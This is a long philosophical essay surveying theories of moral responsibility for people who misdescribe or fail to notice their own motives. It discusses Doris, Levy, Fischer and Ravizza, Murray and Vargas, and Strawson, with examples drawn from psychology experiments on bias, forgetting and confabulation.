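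He gives conversation a similar role. People who cannot explain their own conduct are under social pressure to say something, and Doris takes the choice blindness experiments as evidence that they do so fluently. Their explanations form a story about who they are, which can influence what they do next. Someone who thinks and talks of herself as a person who keeps promises may keep one she would otherwise have broken, even if her record so far is poor. Other people accept parts of the story, challenge others and hold her to what she has said. Mercier notes that if a voter claims to have supported a candidate for a certain promise and later mocks a rival for making the same one, others will think less of him.

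This gives a false explanation some value, but mainly for the future. If the speaker at dinner claims to have been honest and the friend holds them to that claim, the speaker may become more honest. But honesty still did not motivate the original remark, and the friend still has grounds to complain about that.

Conversation can also lead people away from their values. Lambert and Dennett point to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. The experimenter and the participant were cooperating for the sake of science and had reasons to offer each other, so this seems to fit Doris's description of collaboration. Doris agrees that agency depends on the right kind of relationships and institutions, and concedes that he has not said nearly enough about what kind that is.

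### The deep self under manipulation and oppression

Doris's theory is a deep-self theory, which means it holds people responsible for acts that express their real attitudes. In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 version, the deep self consists of the desires people have about their own desires. An addict who takes a drug while wishing the craving did not move her is acting against her deep self, but an addict who is glad to be moved by it is not. Gary Watson's 1975 version contrasts what people merely want with what they value. Doris builds on Watson, but in his theory people can be unaware of their own deep selves.

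Vargas (2018), in *Manipulation, Oppression, and the Deep Self*, argues that such theories go wrong when someone has tampered with the deep self. Suppose a teacher comments generously on students' work until someone, without her knowledge, removes her generosity in workshops only. She becomes dismissive there but remains kind everywhere else. Her behavior expresses the values she now has, but many people would say she is not responsible for it. She would presumably explain her harshness sincerely, and her explanation might describe her current motives correctly without mentioning how she came to have them.

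Doris replies that if the manipulation damages the capacities that responsibility requires, his theory can excuse the victim. He says something similar about Patty Hearst, who was kidnapped in 1974 and later took part in her captors' crimes, because coercive indoctrination on that scale probably impairs a person's ability to form and act on values. If the manipulation does no such damage, Doris accepts that the victim is responsible, but he expects such cases to be very rare.

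Vargas anticipates this and turns to oppression, which is common. People who live under unjust conditions may adapt their preferences to them. A victim of domestic violence may come to believe that she deserves it, and a worker who faces discrimination may come to believe that people like him should earn less. If they act on these values, the theory seems to make them fully responsible for putting up with their treatment. This is especially awkward for Doris because he thinks people discover and even create their values in conversation with others, and in an oppressive society people often learn from such conversations to expect little.

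Doris questions whether adapted preferences are usually values. A prisoner may want the disgusting prison food, but only to survive. A worker who accepts low pay because he sees no alternative might reject the arrangement in any honest discussion of what he cares about. Oppression can also keep people ignorant in ways that excuse them. But some people come to endorse the terms of their own mistreatment, and Doris admits that they are responsible under his theory if they have no other excuse. He adds that denying their responsibility can be paternalistic, particularly when outsiders disagree about whether a way of life is oppressive.

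A stronger reply would use the distinction between attributability and accountability. The worker's acceptance of low pay may really reflect what he now values, and it would be condescending to deny that. But that doesn't entitle anyone to blame him for it, since he had no fair chance to form other values. Doris could give this reply, especially as he already finds the idea of fair opportunity promising. However, he could no longer move directly from "this act expresses your values" to "you deserve my anger", which is how he connects agency to blame. He would have to add a condition about how people acquired their values.

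### Forgetting

Murray, in *Why Value Values?*, argues that a theory based on values cannot explain why people might be responsible for slips, in which they act intentionally but contrary to their own preferences, for example by leaving something undone. Slips include forgetting a friend's birthday and forgetting a child in a hot car, which killed an average of 37 children a year in the United States from 1998. Most people who forget to turn off the stove do not value house fires. A cook who starts a fire this way may have turned on the stove because he loves home-cooked meals. That value helped cause the fire, but people blame him for forgetting, not for loving home-cooked meals.

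Doris thinks many slips reveal something about a person's values. The cook may be negligent because he cares too little about precautions such as checking the stove. This explanation works best when there is a pattern, such as when someone has left the stove on several times and never changed his habits. With a single lapse, the fire may be the only evidence that he cared too little. It is then circular to infer a defect in his values from the fire and use that defect to explain why he is to blame for it.

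When there is no relevant value, Doris is inclined not to hold the person responsible. He notes that American prosecutors bring charges in only about half of cases where a child dies in a hot car, and that "I just forgot" is sometimes an acceptable excuse. If people routinely blame each other for slips, he is prepared to say they should do so less. That seems humane, and may well be correct, for a conscientious parent who has lost a child in this way.

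Doris's answer from values is less convincing for everyday cases. Murray points out that people hold each other responsible for slips, such as forgetting an anniversary, and doubts that such cases are rare enough to treat as exceptions. Murray instead proposes blaming people for failing to use a capacity, such as vigilance, when they could and should have used it. This explains why someone can be blameworthy for forgetting an anniversary even when the marriage matters a great deal to them. Doris could reply that remembering is part of valuing a marriage, but this would imply that a loving spouse who forgets once values the marriage less than everything else in their life suggests.

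## The view that blame requires awareness

Someone who forgets an anniversary is unaware at the time of the fact that makes their behavior hurtful. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this excuses them. In a 2014 book, he defended the consciousness thesis, according to which people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. This conflicts with Doris's theory, which allows that people can be responsible for expressing values they do not know they have.

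On Levy's view, as Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, a blameworthy person must be conscious of something that makes the act bad, under an appropriate description. They need not be aware of everything that influences them, since nobody could meet that standard. But knowing that one is moving a knife is not enough if one does not know that there is a person in front of it. The requirement concerns how the situation seems to the person, so a man who steals a bag from someone he takes for a poor widow can be blameworthy even if she is rich and had thrown the bag away.

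Levy uses "consciousness" to mean access to information, not the way experiences feel. Information is conscious in his sense if it is shaping what a person does or thinks and would easily come to mind in response to ordinary cues. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, discuss his example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While getting dressed, she chooses a necklace because her spouse gave it to her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date is influencing her, but it has not come to mind despite plenty of reminders, so Levy does not think she is responsible for forgetting.

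In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) disputes Levy's claim that how experiences feel is irrelevant to responsibility. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) agrees with Levy that moral agents need access to information but don't need feelings, and extends the point to machines.

### Why awareness might matter

Levy's two main arguments rest on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later developed. According to this theory, the mind has many specialized systems, and most information reaches only a few of them. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for planning, decision-making, speech, long-term memory and emotion all at once.

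Levy argues first that people express their own outlook only through what they do consciously. A person's outlook consists of many attitudes taken together, so an act expresses it only if those attitudes could have conflicted with the act and stopped it. Information that the brain does not broadcast never interacts with most of those attitudes.

His other argument is about control. People who control an act can adjust it in response to almost any kind of reason. Unconscious processes can guide complicated behavior, but mainly through practiced routines, such as changing gear in a car. A routine responds only to the cues the person learned with it.

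Levy illustrates both arguments with the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian with a history of sleepwalking. One night in 1987, Parks got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometers to his in-laws' house, strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. A jury acquitted him on the grounds that he had been asleep. Levy thinks Parks could drive there by practiced routine but could not take in that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop, and so his values could not influence what he did.

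Levy extends this reasoning to people who are fully awake. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants rated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants preferred the man whichever quality he had, and they rated that quality as more important for the job. Levy thinks that someone who would have rejected the decision if they had recognized it as sexist is not responsible for the sexism. They checked a confabulated criterion against their values and found it acceptable, but they had no chance to check the bias that produced it. As in the stocking study, the results do not show which individuals the bias affected, but Levy's conclusion is about anyone it did affect.

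### Knowing what one is doing without knowing why

People who misdescribe their motives can still meet Levy's condition, because they may know what makes an act wrong without knowing why they did it. In a 1973 experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Only 10% of the students told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. A student who walked past might not have realized how much the hurry affected him. Levy still considers him responsible, because he apparently knew he was leaving someone in need of help and could weigh that against his values.

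A voter might know that a candidate plans to close a homeless shelter but not that the order of the names on the ballot tipped her vote. Doris counts the order as a defeater. Levy holds that she was aware enough to be responsible, because she knew what she was voting for.

The police chief experiment is different because the hidden influence is also what makes the decision wrong. Participants favored a man because he was a man, and they did not know they were doing so. Preferring a streetwise candidate to an educated one would not be objectionable in itself.

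Levy's view of the dinner-party remark therefore depends on whether the motive made it wrong. If the remark would have been wrong coming from anyone, the speaker has no excuse. If only the cruelty made it wrong, Levy's thesis implies that a speaker who did not notice the cruelty is not responsible for the wrong. A speaker who noticed the cruelty and lied about it would have no excuse in either case.

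The friend's main complaint was about the cruelty, so it is hard to accept that failing to notice it could make the speaker blameless. Levy could say that the speaker is indirectly responsible because they once sensed an unpleasant truth about themselves and chose not to think about it. But that may never have happened. King and Carruthers add that blame for an earlier lapse is often too slight to account for the blame people think the later act deserves.

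Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, apply the consciousness thesis to good motives too. They argue that Huck Finn lacked the access he needed to assess what made helping Jim right, so he does not deserve the praise Arpaly gives him. They think people who disagree rely on a mistaken everyday picture of what consciousness does. Accepting this argument means giving up a firm judgment about Huck because of a theory of the brain. The argument is persuasive only if unconscious attitudes are cut off from the rest of what a person cares about.

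Timmerman and Clancy (2015) question Levy's argument in a review of his book. They suggest that many unconscious attitudes would become conscious if the person cared enough about the matter, so if an attitude stays hidden, that may reveal something about the person's other values. Suppose two people favor the male police chief without realizing it. One would be horrified to find out, and the other would not mind. Neither checked the bias against their values, so Levy's argument seems to excuse them equally. But the second person would have accepted the bias even after checking it, so their excuse seems undeserved.

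Timmerman and Clancy also challenge Levy's claim that the attitudes behind implicit bias tend to be morally neutral in themselves. They point out that someone can pursue his own interests and ignore everyone else's without noticing, and that the attitudes behind this selfishness probably include an objectionable stance toward other people. A mental link between men and careers, by contrast, may be only a belief about statistics. The dinner-party speaker's wish to see a friend wince is much more like the selfish person's stance than like such a belief.

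### If there are no conscious attitudes

In 2012, two years before Levy's book appeared, Matt King and Peter Carruthers raised a more radical problem. They cited evidence that no conscious mental state plays the causal role of a judgment, decision or evaluation. For example, someone who silently says "I'll tell her the truth" may be conscious of the words while the decision is unconscious. They did not consider this settled, but they argued that moral theories should assume as little as possible about how the mind works, so theories of responsibility should not depend on conscious attitudes.

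Levy answered the same year in *A Role for Consciousness After All*. He argued that even if people cannot observe their attitudes directly, they reliably learn what many of them are, and this knowledge changes how they behave. Someone who learns of their own decision can reconsider it, whether they observed it directly or heard it in inner speech. This seems right, and it preserves the distinction Levy needs between attitudes people know about and attitudes they do not. It does not help the cruel speaker, who also interpreted their own mind but concluded that their motive was honesty.

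King and Carruthers's later argument is more modest. They accept the global workspace theory and agree that consciousness is relevant to responsibility, but deny that it is necessary. Their main reason is that the brain evaluates information before broadcasting it. At a noisy party, people often notice their own name in a conversation they were not following. Some part of the mind must have been monitoring that conversation and judged the name important enough to interrupt.

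Perhaps something similar happened to the woman with the necklace. A wedding photo in the hallway may have activated her knowledge of the date, but her plans with friends outcompeted it for her attention. If so, her forgetting partly reflects her priorities. King and Carruthers think people would blame her less if she had been occupied with urgent work, and more if she had been occupied with her fantasy football league.

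They offer another explanation of why Parks was not responsible. Most of the brain areas involved in evaluation and decision-making are inactive during sleepwalking, so Parks's values had no influence on what he did. That could excuse him whether or not unconscious acts in general are excusable. If this explanation is right, Levy cannot easily generalize from sleepwalkers to people who are awake, because a waking person's unconscious processes can still draw on that person's values.

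This undermines Levy's first argument, but it does less to establish blame in any particular case. King and Carruthers concede that we usually cannot know which thoughts a forgetful person's brain activated. They also accept that if a thought loses the competition for attention, that does not by itself show that the woman cares too little about her marriage. A busy person's mind may set something aside for now without judging it unimportant.

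Even so, they think that awareness often affects how much blame someone deserves. Choosing words carefully to wound someone is worse than snapping at them after a hard day, even if the words are the same. On this view, a dinner-party speaker who did not recognize their own cruelty can still be blameworthy, though probably less so than one who planned it. This fits ordinary reactions better than excusing the speaker completely.

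### Responding to a reason one is aware of

Hatcher's *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness* (2022) also defends an awareness requirement, but a weaker one than Levy's. Hatcher gives the name Zac to the thief who thinks he is robbing a poor widow, and imagines that Zac's only motive is an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. The woman's apparent poverty makes it harder for Zac to take the bag, but he takes it anyway. Zac is completely unaware of his motive, yet still seems blameworthy.

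Hatcher considers this a counterexample to Levy, who requires the conscious information to guide what the person does. Levy might reply that the woman's poverty does shape Zac's thinking, since it makes him hesitate. Either way, Hatcher's own requirement clearly covers Zac. It allows blame only for what people do because of, or in spite of, a reason they are conscious of. People are conscious of a reason if they can use it in deliberate reasoning without further prompting.

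The dinner-party speaker meets this requirement on either account of what made the remark wrong. They knew it would hurt, which is a reason against saying it even if honesty might have outweighed it. The requirement also allows blame in some cases of forgetting. Hatcher discusses Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she spends hours sorting out her children's trouble at school. When she shut the car door, she knew the dog was inside and the day was hot. She can be blameworthy for not making sure then that she would remember. This reasoning is harder to apply to a forgotten anniversary, because the person may not have thought about the date for months.

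Some effects of implicit bias remain excusable. In one example, Frankie kindly brings a Black coworker his favorite drink, but she also shows subtle signs of discomfort because of a bias she doesn't know she has. If she doesn't know she is showing discomfort, she cannot use her reasons for being kind to stop herself, and Hatcher's requirement rules out directly blaming her for it. If she felt the discomfort coming and let it show, she could be blameworthy.

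Hatcher wants an argument that does not depend on the global workspace theory, because scientists and philosophers dispute what Levy draws from it. Chandra Sripada argues that people can have enough control without bringing all their attitudes together, and Liad Mudrik and colleagues argue that unconscious processes can also integrate information. Hatcher starts instead from the idea that people are blameworthy only for how they respond to reasons that their minds represent, consciously or not. Chimpanzees also respond to reasons, as when they detect a rival's motives and attack, but they are not blameworthy, because only persons can be. Hatcher infers that blame requires a way of responding to reasons that only persons have. The capacity for deliberate reasoning makes someone a person, so this way of responding must involve reasons available to such reasoning, which are the reasons the person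 is conscious of.

One could object that people can grasp different reasons than chimpanzees can, and that people can respond to moral reasons unconsciously once they have the necessary concepts. Hatcher replies that if those concepts are as simple as the concept of pain, chimpanzees may have them too, and if they are as sophisticated as those in some moral theories, many people lack them. He sees no independent reason to think that the concepts are simple enough for people to have but too sophisticated for chimpanzees.

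His inference about persons is weaker. Only library members can lose their membership for shouting, but that does not mean they shout in a special way. Perhaps only persons are blameworthy because only they can reason about their conduct at all, even if they are not in a position to reason about every consideration that moves them.

Some autistic people find it difficult to identify their own emotions, and may be unable to say whether they acted out of anger or anxiety. They still seem responsible for breaking a promise when they remember making it and know that someone is relying on it. If they are, that counts against any view on which blame requires knowing one's motive. It is less of a problem for Hatcher, because the reason for keeping the promise is a fact about another person. But his view would excuse them more often for things like an irritated tone of voice, which they might notice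 only by monitoring how they feel.

### How much blame this leaves

Levy uses the consciousness thesis to excuse sleepwalkers and people with biases they do not know about. In *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, Caruso (2015) accepts the thesis and argues that it excuses many more people, including some who are unaware of how their situation influences them.

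One of Caruso's examples is an experiment in which participants made sentences from lists of words and could then report that they had finished only by interrupting a conversation. Of those who had seen words related to rudeness, 67% interrupted, compared with 38% of those who had seen neutral words and 16% of those who had seen words related to politeness. Another example is a study of Israeli parole judges, who granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to 65% after a food break. Caruso accepts the researchers' explanation that making repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

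King and Carruthers note that there is no consensus about the nature or extent of such situational effects. Even if both findings are sound, they do not support Caruso equally well. He thinks the people who interrupted were probably not conscious of being rude and had some confabulated reason in mind instead. But although the list of words made them more likely to interrupt, they presumably knew they were breaking into someone's conversation, which is what made it rude.

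The judges are a better example for Caruso. Refusing parole is not wrong in itself, but it is unfair to refuse a prisoner because the judge is tired. A judge who believed that the refusal rested on the facts of the case would not have known it was unfair. Such a judge resembles the people who favored the male police chief, and Levy has no obvious way to excuse them without also excusing the judge.

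Caruso concludes that people are less responsible than commonly thought, but not that the consciousness thesis rules out all responsibility. To argue from the thesis to general skepticism about blame, he would need to show that hidden influences nearly always keep people from knowing what makes their acts right or wrong. He calls the extent of these influences an open empirical question. He would also have to rule out indirect responsibility, such as that of a judge who knew about the effects of fatigue but chose to skip breaks anyway.

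Caruso and Levy both believe that nobody ever truly deserves blame, but for different reasons. Levy argues that luck undermines responsibility. If that argument succeeds, it applies equally to people who understand their own motives perfectly.

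## Reasons-responsiveness views

Levy thinks people can adjust an act flexibly only when they are conscious of what makes it matter. Other philosophers agree that controlling an act means being able to respond to reasons, but do not make consciousness a condition of this ability. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out an influential version of this view in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*.

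Their view draws on cases in which a person could not have acted differently. Suppose a man sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save her, and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, someone with access to his brain would have given him an irresistible urge to stay put if he had been about to jump in. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) still treats the man as responsible, because nobody interfered and he decided for his own reasons. Fischer concludes that responsibility requires only guidance control, not regulative control, which is real access to alternatives.

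An agent has guidance control of an act if the mechanism, or process, that leads to it is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive. Ordinary deliberation is one such process. The man on the shore could not have acted otherwise, but the process by which he decided could have led to a different decision if the reasons had been different.

### Testing the process by changing the reasons

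Moderate responsiveness combines receptivity, the ability to recognize reasons, with reactivity, the ability to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with someone who pays $50 for a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. To test the process behind the purchase, we keep that process fixed and imagine the ticket costs $5 million. If the buyer would recognize the price as a sufficient reason not to buy, the process is receptive to at least one reason.

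Fischer and Ravizza require regular receptivity, which means that the imagined situations in which a person recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. One such situation is not enough, because a buyer who would balk at $5 million but see nothing wrong with $6 million is not responding to the price in any intelligible way.

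The standard for reactivity is much lower. It requires only one possible situation in which the same process operates and the person recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. That reason need not be moral. Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them.

The dinner-party speaker passes this test easily. If the friend had come straight from a funeral, the speaker would presumably have seen a reason to say something kinder. If the speaker would have held back only because the friend's publisher was at the table, that would be enough for reactivity but not for receptivity to moral reasons.

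Alfred Mele objected that the standard for reactivity is too low. He imagined Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have left the house if it had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because his fear is strong but not irresistible. They would not blame him, however. On their view, responsibility makes someone a candidate for blame, and whether to blame them is a further question. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter test, on which responding only to something as drastic as a fire might not be enough. Coates and Swenson make responsibility a matter of degree. Roughly, the less the situation would have to change for a person to respond, the more responsible that person is.

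Researchers can sometimes change the reasons real people have for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reports that people with addictions avoid drugs when a police officer is beside them, and that modest rewards can persuade them to abstain. This is good evidence that their desires are not literally irresistible, although their control may still be impaired.

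The process must also be the agent's own. This excludes a process that a manipulator has just installed in someone's brain, however well it responds to reasons. According to Fischer, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, usually during their moral education. They come to see that their choices affect the world, and to accept that others may fairly resent or thank them for what they do. These beliefs must rest on appropriate evidence. Ownership therefore depends on the person's history and view of themselves, so changing the reasons they have would not show whether the process is their own.

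### Why a false report need not matter

Suppose two speakers at a dinner party make the same remark to a friend, and their thoughts and feelings are identical until they have made it. The next day, one explains the remark by saying that a friend deserves the truth, while the other admits to wanting to see the friend wince. Both had the same guidance control over the remark. Explaining it is a separate act, produced by its own process, and the friend can judge that act on its own.

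Reasons-responsiveness views give a strong argument that people can still be blameworthy when they misdescribe their motives. The argument also covers a speaker who already believed, while speaking, that their motive was honesty, since what counts is whether they would have recognized and acted on reasons to keep quiet. Similarly, whatever the stocking shoppers said about position, they would presumably have rejected the right-hand pair if it had had a hole in it.

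The argument covers only control. Fischer treats the epistemic condition separately, so someone could have guidance control and still have an excuse based on ignorance.

A false report of motive can also mislead others about how the agent would have responded to different reasons. Nobody can observe this directly, so others often have to ask the agent, and someone who is wrong about why they acted may be equally wrong about what would have stopped them. The friend might learn more by remembering how the speaker behaved on other evenings, when there was more reason to be kind.

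### When a non-reason tips the decision

Whether a process responds to reasons depends on how we describe it, and hidden influences that are not reasons make it hard to choose a description. In Doris's example, ballot order tips a voter's decision. If we describe the process as thinking about the candidates, it responds to reasons, because the voter would have chosen someone else on learning that the favored candidate took bribes. If we describe it as picking the first name on the list, it does not, because it would have led to the same vote however corrupt the candidate was.

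A third description is that the voter thinks about the candidates with a slight bias toward the first name. This is more plausible, since ballot order probably matters most when a voter's other reasons are nearly balanced. This way of thinking would respond to news of a bribe but perhaps not to a small difference between two tax plans. So the voter has guidance control over supporting a candidate they found acceptable, but less clearly over preferring that candidate to a close rival.

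If this is right, it is another reason to think Doris's first premise is too broad. But the answer depends on choosing the third description over the other two. Fischer admits that identifying mechanisms raises puzzles, though he does not consider them fatal. Without a rule for identifying the mechanism, we might first decide whether the voter is to blame and then pick the description that supports that judgment.

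Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms from Fischer's account and asking instead whether the agent, as they were at the time, would have recognized and acted on a suitable range of reasons to do otherwise. This gives the right answer about the man on the shore, who was responsive as long as nobody interfered with his brain. It also avoids having to decide whether ballot order is part of the voter's mechanism.

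Fischer worries that the same difficulty will return, because we would need to distinguish the agent as they actually were from the agent as they would have been. This worry seems justified. Suppose the voter was only half paying attention, and news of a bribe would have shocked them into thinking properly for the first time. It is unclear whether their response would show what they were already like or how the news had changed them.

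Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem that remains even if everyone agrees on which process produced the act. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognize anyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except, inexplicably, yours. He seems to have guidance control, because he is receptive to many reasons and can act on them. Yet he could not have recognized the reason against slapping you. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that this pattern is too odd to count as understandable, they must also excuse Tony for slapping Jessica, although he knows that her pain matters. Todd and Tognazzini think an adequate theory must require that the agent could recognize the actual reason against the act.

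Their requirement matters here because people who misread their motives may miss a reason against acting on them. The dinner-party speaker knew that the remark would hurt, so they could recognize the most obvious reason against it. But if only the cruelty made the remark wrong, they are responsible only if they could also have recognized the cruelty. On this view, a speaker who would have seen it after a moment's honest thought has no excuse, while one who could not have seen it is more like Tony.

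### Owning a process without understanding it

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people must take responsibility for the processes that move them, but they do not require people to know what those processes are. If they did, a speaker who mistook cruelty for honesty would have taken responsibility for the wrong process. Children learn that their words can hurt people and that others will resent them for it, without learning how the mind produces words. If taking responsibility required an accurate theory of that, almost nobody would be responsible for anything.

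The speaker chose the words, expected them to have an effect, and accepts that a friend can fairly resent a cruel remark. That seems enough for the speaker to own the process, whichever desire prompted the remark. Ownership is more doubtful when people have never had reason to suspect an influence. A voter who has never heard of ballot order effects has taken responsibility for making up their own mind, but perhaps not for a bias toward the first name. One could answer that people take responsibility for their deliberation as a whole, including flaws they do not know about. That is plausible, but ownership then becomes much less useful for deciding which influences belong to the person.

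Learning about psychology could threaten ownership too. Suppose someone reads about the stocking and photograph experiments and concludes that their choices hardly ever affect what they do. They no longer have one of the beliefs that Fischer and Ravizza require for ownership, so the theory implies that they may no longer be responsible.

Mele presented a similar case, in which Phil becomes convinced that determinism rules out moral responsibility. Phil stops seeing himself as a fair target of resentment, but he still acts and cares about other people. Fischer and Ravizza compared him to a sailor who knows that the rudder is broken and becomes passive about where the boat goes. Phil does not sound passive, however. By 2006, Fischer was willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of reactive attitudes.

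Dropping it would make Phil responsible, but it would not help a reader of the experiments who doubts that their own choices have any effect. A better reply is that the experiments do not support such a sweeping doubt. A shopper can be wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings and still be right that she has them because she chose them.

### Abilities that people fail to use

Fischer and Ravizza test the process behind a particular act, while other philosophers start with what the person is able to do. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, discusses Susan Wolf's view that responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Dana Nelkin has defended a related view. On Wolf's account, someone who does right for the right reasons deserves praise even if they could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only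 if they were able to do right. Neither judgment depends on how people describe their motives, so Huck can deserve praise if Arpaly is right about what moved him.

People can have an ability and fail to use it. A pianist who plays a wrong note still has the ability to play the piece. Likewise, a speaker who did not notice their cruelty may have been able to notice it. It is hard to tell an unused ability from a missing one, because the behavior looks the same. Williams points out that even someone raised as a racist might be open to an appeal to fairness or compassion, so it is difficult to establish what they are unable to see. Williams adds that people with less moral ability will behave badly more often, so on Wolf's view, the people we most need to hold responsible are less responsible.

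Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit connect this ability to blame. They argue that people respond to reasons partly because they are sensitive to what others expect of them, so telling someone that they could have been kinder may help them become able to be kinder. This fits the dinner party example, where the speaker might see the cruelty only after the friend names it. But if the speaker gained the ability from the complaint, it is harder to see why they deserved the complaint. McGeer and Pettit could reply that the speaker already knew how friends react to cruelty, and that expecting such a reaction can make people more careful before anyone complains.

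In *Vigilance and Control*, Murray and Vargas explain responsibility for forgetting in terms of an ability the agent had but did not use. Randy promises Al that he will buy bourbon on the way to the office. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, passes the liquor store, and remembers only when he arrives. Al blames him. But Randy did not decide to break his promise, and no desire or judgment seems to explain why he broke it. If he tells Al that he forgot because he slept badly, he may be wrong about the cause, but there was no motive for him to misdescribe. If Randy is responsible anyway, blame does not always require a motive, let alone accurate knowledge of one.

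Murray and Vargas say Randy failed to be appropriately vigilant. Vigilance is the capacity to become aware of morally or practically relevant considerations for acting. It relies on what psychologists call cognitive control, which monitors competing demands on attention and can interrupt a routine such as walking to work. Randy had the capacity and the information, and his commitment to Al made it reasonable to expect him to use them.

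Murray and Vargas contrast him with Faye, who is broke and walks past a store whose next customer, its millionth, will win a huge cash prize. Faye could have won by walking in, but she is not at fault, because she had no way of knowing about the prize.

Murray and Vargas think that whether someone has an ability depends on more than how we predict they will behave. A writer may be able to meet a deadline even if everyone expects them to miss it. So Randy can have the capacity for vigilance even if he often forgets errands.

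In *What Does It Say About Me*, Greenberg discusses an objection to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of negligence that also applies here. The fact that someone failed to use a capacity they had does not explain why the failure reflects badly on them. Murray and Vargas could answer that friendship includes a commitment to give some attention to the other person's concerns. That explains why Al has a complaint, but it does not show that Randy cares too little about Al, so Al's blame should probably be mild.

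The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of attention that makes Randy's forgetting look more motivated. On this model, the mind assigns a value to each thing a person could attend to, and the person attends to whatever has the highest value. Near the store, the bourbon's value should have risen above the paper's, but the paper's stayed higher. The processes that assign these values learn to follow a person's aims, which supports the claim that Randy had control.

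But if the model is right, something like a preference did lie behind Randy's omission, and he could misdescribe it. For instance, he might call his forgetfulness an accident when he routinely puts his work ahead of his friends' requests.

### Learning from a false explanation

People often look back on what they did and try to do better, and a false explanation can misdirect their efforts. If the dinner-party speaker thinks the remark was honest but clumsy, they may practice giving bad news more gently. They are responding to a good reason to change, but they change only their delivery and humiliate the friend again at the next dinner.

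In an afterword to the 2006 article, Fischer discusses the extreme case of Michael Ross, who killed eight women and was executed in Connecticut in 2005. Ross wrote that he had told himself each murder was "a fluke". He thought of himself as a good person and ignored the repetition because it "didn't fit in with my perception of myself". Ross believed he had a form of psychopathy, and some psychiatrists agreed, so there are other reasons to question his control. But his account illustrates how someone can avoid seeing a pattern they urgently need to stop.

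If people who misread their motives become less responsive to reasons over the years, a theory that makes responsibility a matter of degree may imply that they also become less responsible. That would reward persistent self-deception. Fischer and Ravizza can limit this with tracing, the idea that people can be responsible for acts they no longer control because of how they lost control. For example, someone who gets drunk voluntarily may be responsible for what they do afterward. Similarly, someone who dismissed friends' complaints about their cruelty while still able to take them seriously may be responsible for later cruelty that they can no longer recognize. If nobody ever complained and there were no other signs, tracing gives no reason to blame them.

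People can sometimes improve without understanding what went wrong. If Randy wrongly blames his forgetting on age and starts setting reminders on his phone, he will probably bring the bourbon next time. Knowing the cause matters more when different causes need different remedies. An honest but clumsy person needs to learn tact, but learning tact may only make a cruel person harder to catch.

Meghan Griffith has argued that the capacity for narrative contributes to reasons-responsiveness. This is plausible because people can recognize many reasons only by connecting events. A joke about a colleague's accent may seem harmless once, but by the fifth time the joker may owe the colleague an apology. Someone who treats each joke as an isolated incident will not see why. Fischer also connects responsibility with narrative, but he thinks people value acting freely as a form of self-expression, like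 writing a sentence in the story of their lives. One could accept Fischer's view without making narrative skill a condition of responsibility.

To learn from their conduct, people must be willing to revise their stories about it when events do not fit. Being good at telling stories is not enough, and it can even make people less responsive to reasons. Participants in the photograph experiment fluently explained choices they had not made, and Ross had a story in which he was a good person. One confabulation is weak evidence that someone is unwilling to revise their stories. But a speaker who hears the same complaint from friend after friend, and always concludes that people cannot handle honesty, is probably less responsive to reasons than their fluent explanations suggest.

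## Quality-of-will views

Philosophers who hold quality-of-will views think people deserve praise or blame for the good will, ill will or indifference toward others that their acts express. Someone who never learns from complaints may have little control over their cruelty, but the friend they hurt will probably mind the cruelty more than the lack of control, and these philosophers put that concern first.

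The idea comes from Strawson, who argued that resentment responds to the attitude behind an injury. He added that in cases such as insults, deliberate rudeness or good manners, the attitude may be all that benefits or injures us. The dinner-party remark is partly like this, because the speaker wanted the words to hurt, but the friend would have been disappointed even to overhear a stranger call the novel dull.

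Strawson explains excuses in the same way. Someone who pleads that he didn't realize what he was doing, or that somebody pushed him, is saying that he caused the injury but didn't lack the goodwill we demand. Other pleas, such as that he is only a child, give us reason to stop resenting him and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Strawson calls this the objective attitude, and one of the grounds he gives for adopting it is that a person is acting out "unconscious purposes".

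A hidden motive alone does not exempt someone, because Strawson is describing people who are incapable of ordinary relationships. The dinner-party speaker can quarrel with friends and make up with them. A hidden wish to hurt someone is not an ordinary excuse either, since it is itself a lack of goodwill.

### What counts as someone's will

Later philosophers have disagreed about what a will is. In *Qualities of Will*, Shoemaker (2014) finds three answers in their work: a person's character, their judgment, or their regard for others. He argues that none of these alone can explain all our reactions, especially our mixed feelings about people with psychopathy, clinical depression or dementia. He argues instead that we react in different ways to different qualities of will.

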